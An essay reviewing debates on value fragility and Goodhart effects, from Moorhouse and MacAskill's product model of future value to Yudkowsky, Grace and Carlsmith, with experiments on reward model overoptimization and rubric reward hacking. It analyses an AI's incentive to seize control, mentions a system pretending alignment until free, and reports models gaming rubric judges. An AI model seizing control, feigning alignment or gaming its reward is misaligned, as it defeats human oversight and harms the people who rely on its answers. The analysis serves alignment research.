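Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill apply the product rule to the whole future of humanity in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. They assign a value of 0 to extinction and 1 to the best feasible future, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is worth 0.3 if having it for certain is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future worth more than 0.5 mostly great, and one worth more than 0.9 a eutopia.

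By this benchmark, a future that "loses most of its value" can be a very pleasant place to live. Moorhouse and MacAskill's main example is a common-sense utopia with a hundred billion happy people, free to do almost anything that harms nobody, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. They admit that most people would prefer the certainty of this utopia to a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction, but conclude that this intuition is mistaken. In the 2026 *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against assuming that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value would be barren. He says that all the joy and discovery in it would be real, and that it could be wildly better than the present.

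The common-sense utopia might be far too small, if a galaxy full of flourishing people is billions of times better than one solar system of them. Its citizens might own digital minds and treat them far less well than they could. If they gave those minds full voting rights instead, the fast-growing digital population might soon control society, which would be a disaster on moral views that give human values special importance. People might fill the world with blissful machines that have no autonomy or friendships, or with lives that are each excellent but nearly identical. They might also ban the most valuable experiences, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs. Many of these questions have no safe answer, because what is required on one reasonable moral view is catastrophic on another.

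Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, by most moral standards, the present world already contains a single flaw that greatly reduces its value. For an opponent of abortion, the flaw is more than 70 million abortions a year. For a cosmopolitan, it is the deaths of millions of children from easily preventable diseases. A single problem can also greatly reduce one person's wellbeing. Someone with good work, good friends and severe chronic pain is one problem away from the best life, but their wellbeing may be closer to that of an average life.

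Only some of these examples support the product rule. If digital minds outnumber people a thousand to one, adding up everyone's welfare already makes the treatment of digital minds almost all that matters. The same is true of the size of the future. The example of identical lives is better evidence for the product rule, because the value of happiness there seems to depend on variety. But it doesn't follow that happiness without variety is worth almost nothing.

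### How rarely a product is high

As an illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5 for any N, but the expected product is 1/2^N. They also list six scores, 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of 0.021.

The factors may not be independent, since a society that reasons well about one moral question may reason well about the others. MacAskill, in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), considers the opposite extreme, where all the factors are equal. The expected product is then 1/(N + 1), so with five factors it is 1/6 instead of 1/32, even though each factor's average is unchanged.

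| Number of factors | Chance that the product exceeds 0.5, independent | Same chance, all factors equal | Expected product, independent | Expected product, all factors equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 15% | 29% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3.3% | 21% | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.08% | 13% | 0.031 | 0.17 |

Even a weak correlation between the factors makes a high product much more likely. Suppose that one time in ten a common cause makes all five factors equal, and otherwise they are independent. The correlation between any two factors is then 0.1, but the chance that the product exceeds 0.5 rises from 0.08% to about 1.4%.

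MacAskill concludes that a single decision-maker who settles every important question might produce a better future on average than many separate ones, even if it does somewhat worse on each question, because it has a better chance of getting everything right at once. He urges great care with this argument because centralised power has a terrible record. The argument would apply equally to a single AI that shaped the whole future from one specification, provided that a specification right about some coordinates tended to be right about the rest.

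The chances in the table compare the product with a perfect score, which is stricter than the definition of a mostly-great future. With five independent factors, the 99.99th percentile of the product is about 0.64, so a mostly-great future needs only half of that, or 0.32. About 0.6% of futures reach it. (Moorhouse and MacAskill use the 99.9th percentile in this illustration, which gives a best feasible value of 0.48.)

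The range of the scores matters even more. An AI that meets most of its specification should score higher than a random draw between 0 and 1. If it scores between 0.9 and 1 on each of five factors, the product averages 0.77 and never falls below 0.59. But with 100 such factors, the average product is under 0.01. The danger for a nearly correct specification therefore comes from small losses on many factors.

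A narrow target can still be a likely one if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, compares great futures with flying machines. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed for them. The random draws represent a future in which nobody is trying especially hard to achieve the best outcome.

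### Fussy and easygoing moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if few futures count as mostly great on it, and easygoing if many do. More precisely, they call a view fussy if the chance of a mostly-great future is very low, say under 1%, given that humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes.

A view can be fussy even if it doesn't multiply factors together. On an unbounded view, there is no limit to how good the world can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most plausible unbounded views are linear, so that twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on a linear view an ideal civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect value per unit of resources to be heavy-tailed,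 with a few uses far better than nearly all the others. If they are right, then on a linear view an AI could settle every reachable galaxy, make the inhabitants happy and still lose most of the achievable value by choosing a second-rate use of the resources.

On a bounded view, value has a maximum. If that maximum applies to the whole universe, including any alien civilisations, humans can change the total only slightly. The value curve is almost straight over such a small range, so the view is linear in practice. A view is easygoing only if it limits the value of the difference humanity makes, and the limit is low enough for people to get close to it.

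A world's value depends on how a moral view combines good and bad things. Suppose g units of good add 1 − e^(−g) and b units of bad subtract 1 − e^(−b). A world with 10 units of good and 1 of bad is then worth 0.37, while a world with 5 units of good and no bad is worth 0.99. If the view instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the curve, the mixed world has 9 net units and is worth 0.9999, slightly more than the world with no bad.

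Valuing good and bad separately leads to extreme fussiness about bad things. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star is worth half the maximum, and an equal amount of bad is worth minus half. Then a civilisation spread across 10^22 stars cannot be worth more than half the maximum if there is that much bad around just one of them.

Subtracting bad from good first gives an easygoing view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. On this view, if a million galaxies of good exactly cancel a vast amount of bad, the whole is worth no more than extinction, yet adding one utopia around one star makes it mostly great. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, their 2025 summary of the essay, a reader, OscarD, suggests multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off, so that one more happy star system would change very little. MacAskill replies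 that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed the simplest view of this kind, and agrees that it avoids the problem. But he thinks it would probably make near-term extinction look very desirable, and that it would make the value of one part of the world depend on unrelated parts.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy, largely because they reject easygoing views for their strange implications. But linear views, which are fussy, have strange implications too. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to the solar system. A reader who finds this harder to accept than the sudden jump from worthless to mostly great that easygoing views imply has reason to keep an easygoing view.

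Someone unsure which view is right could average across them. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on each of two bounded views and 0.0001 on an unbounded one. With equal confidence in all three, it is worth 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. This assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer ways of comparing the views that make this gap larger on the unbounded view, which gives that view more influence over choices among good futures.

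### Substitutes and longer lists

One good thing can often make up for the lack of another, but the product model leaves little room for this. A person without a partner may have close friends, and a society with little art may have a great deal of science. Suppose each of the five factors has a substitute with its own independent score, and only the better of the two counts. The chance that the product exceeds 0.5 then rises from 0.08% to 1.4%, and the expected product rises from 0.031 to 0.13. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow for one kind of substitution, since on a bounded view a civilisation can make up for using resources inefficiently by using more of them. They do not think this helps on a linear view, where the wasted resources could have produced more value.

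It is also unclear how to count factors. The treatment of digital minds could be one factor, or their welfare, rights and deaths could be three. If a designer splits a factor scored 0.9 into ten and scores each of them 0.9, the product falls to about 0.35, although nothing in the world has changed. The ten scores have to multiply to the original 0.9, so each should be about 0.99.

Splitting a factor into parts also changes the probability distribution each part should have. Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each averages 0.5, so their expected product is 1/32. If each factor is really the product of two similar, independent parts, each part must average about 0.71, and the expected product of all ten parts is still 1/32. Treating each part as equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 would instead give 1/1,024. The model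 therefore cannot show that great futures are rare until someone has justified both the list of factors and the spread of scores on it.

Scores between 0 and 1 also exclude futures that are worse than extinction. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, calls this a major mistake, since humanity could spread suffering wildlife across the universe or mistreat digital minds on a huge scale. Moorhouse says he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep the argument focused, and that they do not think them very unlikely. Allowing negative factors would not fix the model, because two negative factors would multiply to a positive value. Leaving out these futures matters for AI systems because, if a specification omits a coordinate that can fall far below zero, the result can be far worse than a world with no value.

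### When there are too many factors

According to the same forum post, if there are hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth 10^−20 of a near-best one. With independent random draws, 66 factors are enough to produce a value that low. The post concludes that improving the future is probably more important than ensuring that humanity survives, even if improvement is extremely difficult. MacAskill (2025) makes a milder version of this argument in *Better Futures*. If humanity has an 80% chance of survival and would then achieve 10% of the best feasible value, removing all risk to survival gains 2% of that value, while making the surviving future as good as possible gains 72%.

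The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on the summary of *No Easy Eutopia*, objects that extreme fragility also limits the gain from fixing any one factor, because people will still get many others wrong. They might multiply the value of the future by ten and only move it from 10^−10 to 10^−9 of the best possible. If value is the product of five factors, each at 0.5, raising one to 1 gains about 3% of the maximum. With 100 such factors, it gains less than 10^−30 of the maximum.

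Shulman concludes that most of the value at stake lies in worlds that are not fragile, where better reasoning, bargaining and wealth systematically lead people to get things right. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the world is like this and survivors would reach a near-best future. Removing a 20% risk of extinction is then worth 0.2% of the best feasible value from that possibility alone, far more than a tenfold improvement in the fragile case.

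MacAskill replies that the objection works for 100 factors but perhaps not for five. He suggests that efforts may do the most good when value is the product of only a few factors, or when society has already got all but one of them right. If four factors are at 1 and the fifth is at 0.5, raising the fifth to 1 adds half the maximum value. People could also look for changes that improve all the factors together. Moorhouse notes that making the factors more correlated raises the expected value even if none of them improves on average.

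MacAskill accepts Shulman's conclusion for worlds where people would come to share the right values and act on them. He rejects it for worlds where success is easy only because the correct moral view is easygoing. There, the argument has to treat a perfect future as equally important on an easygoing view and a fussy one, and he thinks the two are equal only because both were written as 100%.

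## Whether human values are this sensitive to error

Most futures are far worse than the best one in Moorhouse and MacAskill's product model, but many of them would still be pleasant to live in. *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009), which started the debate over value fragility, made the bleaker claim that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Yudkowsky uses "metamorals" to mean, roughly, the standards people use to judge whether a change in their morals is an improvement. He expects a future without this inheritance to be dull rather than wonderfully alien.

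### What Yudkowsky claimed

Yudkowsky argues that valuable things exist because some goal system values them and acts to bring them about, so they won't appear if the system in control doesn't value them. He also argues that a mind doesn't acquire human values just by being intelligent. His main example is boredom. Any mind has to explore to find good options, but for most goals the best policy is to explore for a while and then keep repeating the best option. People want novelty for its own sake because evolution happened to build them that way. A mind without this desire would see nothing wrong with endless repetition, and if no powerful agent had the desire, nothing would restore it.

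Yudkowsky then imagines minds that each lack one value from an otherwise complete set. A mind without boredom replays a single highly optimised experience until the end of time. A mind that doesn't care whether its feelings are about something real feels that it has made discoveries, found love and helped friends, but it has done none of these things. A mind that doesn't value subjective experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last kind of mind is possible.

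These cases support the narrow claim that losing any one of several values would ruin the future. Yudkowsky adds that "Not every single blow will shatter all value". Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and holds that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value. But it also suggests that people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few. Such a species could lack much of what people care about.

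The broad claim is that almost any slight error ruins everything. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky sometimes seems to believe this too, as when he imagines mutating a "1000-byte exact specification of worthwhile happiness" and expects the resulting value to drop quickly. The three deletions do not establish the broad claim, because each removes a whole value rather than introducing a slight error.

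Even the narrow claim needs the further premise that good lives take resources, and that most other goals are better served by using those resources for something else. Without that premise, a future that nobody optimises for human values could still have value, just as rain is good for farmers although nothing aims it at their fields.

### Deletions and small errors

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk means existential risk), finds "fragile" an odd word for what happens when someone sets a component of value to zero. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but a face generator trained on photographs gets noses right, and almost all of its faces look normal. Leaving boredom out of a list of human values is likewise a mistake someone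 makes when writing the list from memory, which Grace guesses was closer to the plan in 2009. An AI that learns values from a lot of data should make smaller errors.

Grace also cannot think of a value system that is disastrous yet close enough to human values for a well-trained AI to acquire it. An AI with a slightly different concept of justice, or one that values satisfaction a little too much relative to joy, does not sound catastrophic.

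One candidate is the flat budget from an earlier section, where true utility is the sum of the square roots of 100 coordinates and the best state has 1 on each. Suppose an AI learns from worlds in which every coordinate lies between 0.9 and 1.1. In that range, the straight line (1 + x)/2 matches √x to within 0.002. If the AI learns the line and gives one coordinate a slightly higher weight than the rest, it spends the whole budget on that coordinate and leaves the other 99 at zero. This keeps only 10% of the best value, even though the designers included every coordinate.

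A few examples of worlds with a coordinate at zero would expose the mistake, because the line gives such a coordinate a value of 0.5 and the true value is 0. More data shrinks the error, as Grace expects, but only if it includes the kinds of state that optimisation would reach.

A face generator also differs from an optimiser because it produces typical faces rather than searching for the most facelike image possible. When researchers search without constraints for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they tend to get noise and strange high-frequency patterns. Grace's analogy is therefore good evidence that machines can learn complex concepts, but weak evidence about what happens when a powerful system maximises them.

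Grace mentions that the error could also be large if training accidentally produced a system that understands its situation and pretends to share its trainers' values until it is free to act on its own. Its real values could be almost anything, so an argument about small errors would not apply to it.

### Small by what measure

An error can only be small relative to some measure of distance between value systems, and nobody has specified the right one. Yudkowsky's 1,000-byte specification suggests counting altered bits. Suppose it stores a weight of 200 as 11001000. Flipping the last bit changes the weight to 201, but flipping the first changes it to 72. In the standard encoding of text, a plus sign and an asterisk (the multiplication sign in most programming languages) also differ by one bit, so a single flip could turn a sum of values into a product. Value is fragile by this measure, but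 AI training does not produce errors by flipping random bits, so these examples are weak evidence about learned values.

A more relevant measure is how similar two situations are in the AI's own representation of the world. Situations that are similar by this measure may seem very different to people. For example, an AI might represent a friend and a perfect imitation of a friend in nearly the same way, though many people would consider the difference enormous.

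Optimists answer that machine learning is good at finding suitable measures of similarity. Hand-written rules for recognising a tree would be brittle, but trained networks recognise trees well. Pessimists reply that predicting images accurately is different from grouping things as people do. People can check a network's answers about trees, but nobody can state precisely what human values are or confirm that an AI has learned them.

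Part of this disagreement arises because Grace is asking what will probably happen, while many of her critics are asking what anyone could verify beforehand. An engineer designing the world's largest bridge would first run simulations of the new design, rather than rely on the fact that most earlier bridges are still standing. The lack of similar verification is a good reason not to build an AI on the strength of the face analogy, but it is not a reason to expect the AI's values to be disastrous, since an unverified bridge may still stand.

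### What the system does with its errors

Value fragility is sensitivity to change, so a claim about it must specify what changes and how the system then acts. Changing some of the examples an AI learns from may have little effect if it keeps learning, while changing the fixed goal of a maximiser may have a very large effect. Two systems with the same wrong goal can also produce opposite results. The proxy with a narrow spike, for example, led a moderate optimiser close to the best state and a much stronger one close to the worst, although human values and the error in the proxy were the same in both cases.

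People who agree about human values, and about how well an AI can learn them, may still disagree about whether value is fragile because they imagine different futures. Someone who imagines a single maximiser taking over the world overnight will say that it is fragile, while someone who imagines many limited systems, which people keep correcting and replacing, will say that it isn't. If AI systems gain influence gradually, much depends on whether people correct errors faster than that influence grows. Societies already use law and social pressure to correct companies and political movements whose aims differ from the public's, though not always successfully. Studying human values more closely would not show how well the same methods will work on AI.

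### Differences between people as a test

Carlsmith noted that the extremal argument would also apply to differences between people, so the broad claim can be tested on them. If slight differences in values ruin the outcome under extreme optimisation, most people should find one another's ideal futures nearly worthless.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024) gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty today. With much more power, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient systems for producing pleasure, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might consider the other's future a radical loss.

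If the broad claim were true, much smaller differences would be enough. Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, splitting into factions with slightly different conceptions of optimal pleasure. The claim implies that each faction's universe would be worthless to the others. People also disagree about Yudkowsky's own examples. Some of Carlsmith's friends accept a future that repeats the best experience forever, or one in which people have optimal experiences inside machines. If they would still accept it after careful reflection, Yudkowsky's argument implies that their ideal future is about as empty, by his standards, as a universe of paperclips.

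Someone who thinks value is fragile can answer that people would converge on the same values if they reflected for long enough. Their differences would then disappear before anyone optimised, so value could be fragile without making people's ideal futures worthless to one another. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He adds that one common reason for expecting AI values to go wrong also applies to humans. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the first AI minds to be tangles of makeshift parts whose eventual goals depend on the details of how they resolve their internal conflicts, a description that fits human minds fairly well.

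Grace accepts that people's values may differ even after reflection, and treats human values as a region rather than a point. The same person might end up at different places in that region, depending on how their reflection went. If an AI's values also lie inside the region, a future under the AI is no worse in expectation than one under some other human. Grace concedes that a future under the AI could still be a huge loss for someone who would otherwise have controlled part of the future, if they value their own ideal far above other people's. She also thinks people may learn much of their morality from examples, as AI systems do, in which case people and AI systems might make errors of similar size.

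The test gives some reason to doubt the broad claim, but the evidence is thin. Nobody has had the power to rearrange the universe, so people can only imagine what others would do with it. The narrow claim could also be true even if people's ideal futures are good by one another's standards. People have similar bodies and brains, and their upbringings have much in common, so they may rarely differ on the few values whose loss would be ruinous. An AI could match most human judgements more closely than one person matches another and still lack one of those values.

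### When someone else's ideal future is good enough

Some combinations of values are clearly not fragile. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied with a universe run by an agent that wants as many as possible, though the reverse is not true. Values that are mainly about avoiding harm are also easy to satisfy. A person who cares above all that nobody suffers would have little objection to a universe of paperclips or bare rock, as long as making the paperclips involved no suffering. Such a person would not consider a random arrangement of matter a bad outcome, so the final step of the extremal argument fails for their values.

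If an agent cares even a little about other people's values, that can be enough to protect people with modest wants, but it may do nothing for people who always want more. Suppose an agent controls all resources and gives a share s of them to someone else. Its own projects are worth 1 − s to it, and it gives the other person's satisfaction a weight of 1%. If that satisfaction is s/(s + 0.000001), a millionth of the resources provides half of the maximum. The agent does best by giving up about one ten-thousandth of its resources, which gets the person 99% of the maximum. If the person's satisfaction is s, the agent gives up nothing, because it would lose a hundred times as much as it gained from each unit it gave away.

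The agent must also understand what the other person wants, and any mistake about that adds another error to its goal. Carlsmith also asks whether, if humans would live in peace because their wants level off, designers could give AI systems wants that level off too.

### Whether several agents are safer than one

Value fragility may be just as serious a problem when several competing AIs share control, although many people find that case less worrying. If one AI fills its part of the universe with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks, the result is no better than a universe of paperclips alone for people who care about none of these objects.

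Having several AIs can help if some of them might have the right values. Suppose there are ten, each with an independent 10% chance of being right and each with a tenth of the resources. For someone whose satisfaction is proportional to resources, the expected result is 10% of the maximum, the same as with a single AI that has a 10% chance of being right. For someone who needs only a small share, the expected result rises from 10% to 65%, the chance that at least one of the ten is right. If all ten came from the same training process, their errors would probably be similar, and that 65% would be closer to 10%.

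Ordinary society is some evidence that competition can help even people whose values no powerful agent shares. Billions of other people could easily take everything an entirely selfish person owns, but laws, moral norms and the benefits of trade usually stop them. A reader replying to Carlsmith argues that if adding powerful agents with different values were bad in itself, ordinary population growth would be bad too. The reader doubts that a selfish person would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion.

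This comparison is reassuring only if AIs would need people or care about them to some extent. Yudkowsky expects AIs to be so much more powerful than humans that we would have almost nothing to offer in trade and no way to defend ourselves. Carlsmith is sympathetic to this worry. He thinks goodness needs enough power behind it to be protected, but not absolute power.

### Imperfect care for a brother

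Everyday affection also counts against the broad claim. The best-of-N results showed that picking the highest-scoring of many options can favour bad ones if their scores are the noisiest.

Suppose a man wants his brother to have a good life by the brother's own standards, but understands those standards imperfectly. The man then lives for centuries and becomes far more intelligent. If strong optimisation always magnifies errors in this way, he should eventually give his brother a life that the brother deeply regrets. Few people expect they would do this to someone they love. Unless the man's concern for his brother is flawless, which is hard to believe, the argument is missing something.

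It may be missing the way he chooses. The man does not rate a trillion possible lives for his brother and impose the highest-rated one. He can foresee that such a search would favour plans that only look good to him, so he avoids it for his brother's sake. He would also avoid changing himself in any way he expected to end his concern for his brother.

The best answer is that the man can correct himself because he treats his judgement as an estimate of what is good for his brother. An AI whose goal is to maximise a proxy for human values has no reason to distrust a plan for scoring too well. Its designers could instead tell it to treat the proxy as an estimate of those values, but they would then have to define what makes one estimate better than another, and a strong search could exploit mistakes in that definition. The man's confidence in his own future conduct is also weak evidence, since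 power might change him in ways he does not foresee.

The objection still counts against the broad claim. People acting from imperfect motives benefit each other every day, so the danger must come from an imperfect goal combined with a particular kind of search. Anyone who replies that humans search only mildly must also explain why a more intelligent agent would search differently. Both sides can agree about how well the man understands his brother, and their remaining disagreement is about how a far more capable agent would choose its plans.

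### How fragility affects an AI's reasons to take over

If slightly different values lead to very different ideal futures, an AI may dislike a future run by humans as much as people would dislike one run by the AI. This affects whether it would try to seize control. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed attempt is worth 0, and a future under human control is worth h. If the AI has no objection to the means, it gains by trying whenever its chance of success exceeds h. A 2% chance is enough if h is 0.01, but the chance must be better than 90% if h is 0.9.

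Fragility matters much less when a takeover is almost certain to succeed. An AI with a 99.9% chance of success would gain by trying even if it valued the human-run future at 0.99. Even an AI with excellent values might take control, unless it objected on principle. Whether value is fragile would then mainly affect how good the world was afterwards.

When success is less certain, people can reduce the AI's incentive by raising h. An AI that cares mostly about finishing its current task may already be content with human control, because people are unlikely to remake the universe before the task is done. An AI with longer-term goals might accept a promised share of future resources if a small share would give it most of what it wants, but the promise would do little to satisfy an AI that always wants more. People would also need institutions that made the promise credible.

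## What experiments with trained AI systems show

Nobody can test what a powerful AI with slightly wrong values would do to the world, but researchers can train a small system on an imperfect score and then measure something closer to what they wanted. Although these experiments are far removed from the futures in the fragility debate, they involve omitted coordinates, bad weights and faulty measures.

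### A reward model in place of people

Many later experiments build on the one in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because collecting human judgements throughout training is expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the results to serve as proxies. They optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

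The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With the original model's gold score set at 0, the gold score followed d(α − βd) under best-of-N and d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. By the best-of-N formula, the gold score returns to 0 when the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of answers sampled, so a gold score that peaks at 55 answers returns to 0 at about half a million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Even the best of 60,000 answers is one that the original model would occasionally write, so this is weak optimisation compared with what the theory assumes.

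The decline was gentler when the proxy was larger or was trained on more data. A larger language model did not make the decline worse. With 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score could not fall as the proxy score rose. They suggest that optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. They also note that the proxy may lack some of the relevant features, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's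 model. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, since each model gives only one score. It also leaves out any difference between the gold model and real people.

Some language models learn directly from human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these models when GPT-4's judgments are used to measure quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

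Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to study how much extra data helps. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score that any N up to 8,192 could reach. This score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They also prove an upper bound of this form for a simplified model in which the values of answers are independent and normally distributed. If every comparison is relevant to the question, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the largest possible gain by only about 40%. The bound does not limit how much harm optimisation can do.

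### Qualities that rubrics leave out

Rubrics are closer to a value specification, because they list separate criteria. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each question has its own rubric. A language model marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria marked as met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions. In a sample of 500 questions, the rubrics had about 26 criteria each. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and under 9% was on correctness or things to avoid. People can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways it might mislead.

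Mahmoud and colleagues then asked three stronger language models to compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. In the medical run with a reliable training judge, the three preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when they did not. They also scored the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities, again without the rubric. The trained model scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, but lower on factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10), conciseness (2.91) and overall quality (1.02). In science, overall quality fell less, by 0.31, but the trained model won only 38% of comparisons.

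One would expect this pattern from omission, with gains where the rubric puts most of its weight and losses where it puts little. But the evidence has weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once and did not test whether adding the missing criteria would prevent the losses. They also told the judges without a rubric to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, so those judges were looking for the faults that this kind of training tends to produce.

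### Criteria that the judge grades badly

A rubric can also list the right criterion and still fail because the judge scores it wrongly. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with a cheaper training judge, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. At each checkpoint, they examined the criteria the judge had newly credited. The share of this new credit that all three stronger models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a training judge that agreed with the stronger models 92% of the time, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

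Larger models did not behave differently. In medicine, with the cheap judge, the share of rejected credit rose by about 25 percentage points whether the trained model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

The kinds of mistake the judge made also hardly changed during training. Most often, it gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer satisfied only one part. This suggests that the model was triggering the judge's ordinary mistakes more often, rather than reaching strange answers that made the judge fail in new ways. The result is therefore good evidence that training exploits faulty measures, but weaker evidence for extremal Goodhart.

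The harm was limited on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations scored against criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weaker judge reached its best score at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but it still finished well above its starting score. The model trained with the better judge kept essentially all of its gain.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a steeper fall. They trained models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and had both the training judge and a stronger one grade the answers. For the largest model on science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% and then dropped to about 46%, while the training judge's score kept improving. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and averaged 28.2% late in training. Both judges used the same criteria, so the experiment can detect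 bad grading but not omissions from the criteria. The stronger judge is also a language model, and its errors might change as the answers change.

### When easy criteria replace important ones

The largest loss comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study that changed how the criteria combine while keeping the criteria fixed. It scored medical answers in two ways. The first was coverage of detailed rubric criteria, the kind of score that training optimises. The second used separate criteria, written by physicians and kept out of training, for whether the answer gets the decision right for the patient. After training, a model with 4 billion parameters had raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' criteria had fallen from 54.1 to 26.0.

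After training, the model wrote four times as much. When told only that a baby had a fever, it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to see how the changes affected the reward. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore omit the most important advice and still score higher by mentioning something trivial. The criteria included the important advice, but the reward was a sum, so points from easy criteria could make up for leaving it out.

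The table shows what happened when the researchers trained the model with different versions of the reward.

| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of the criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups that count only if every criterion in them holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
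| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Changing how the criteria were combined recovered between a third and two fifths of the loss, while new weights and shorter answers didn't help. This resembles the flat-budget example, where a linear proxy did far more damage than slightly wrong weights. Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed the same kind of reversal to omission, which probably still plays a part, because even the best version in the table left the model 17 points below where it started. A judge who gives one overall score may also mark down faults that no criterion mentions, so using one may have repaired some omissions.

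The damage did not require much optimisation. In a repeat of the medical run, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 training steps, and ended at 23.8. A language model, rather than clinicians, again did the grading, using the physicians' written criteria.

Training on a sum of criteria did not always do harm. In a similar comparison across four fields, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges without a rubric preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. The researchers do not know why writing improved, though they suggest the model may have worked new material into the text instead of appending it. The medical data did not cause the decline in medicine. When the same model learned to imitate example answers from the rubric dataset, without maximising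 a reward, its score on the physicians' criteria rose to 66.3.

### Whether wider rubrics helped

Including a quality in the rubric does not guarantee that it will improve. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to chat and sorted its rubric criteria into five groups, such as factual reliability and communication style. As the total score rose, the score on criteria about conciseness fell. The groups that improved had much more weight than those that stagnated or declined, which suggests that the weights caused the difference. Each question's rubric also covered only two to five of the groups, so some rubrics left out entire groups.

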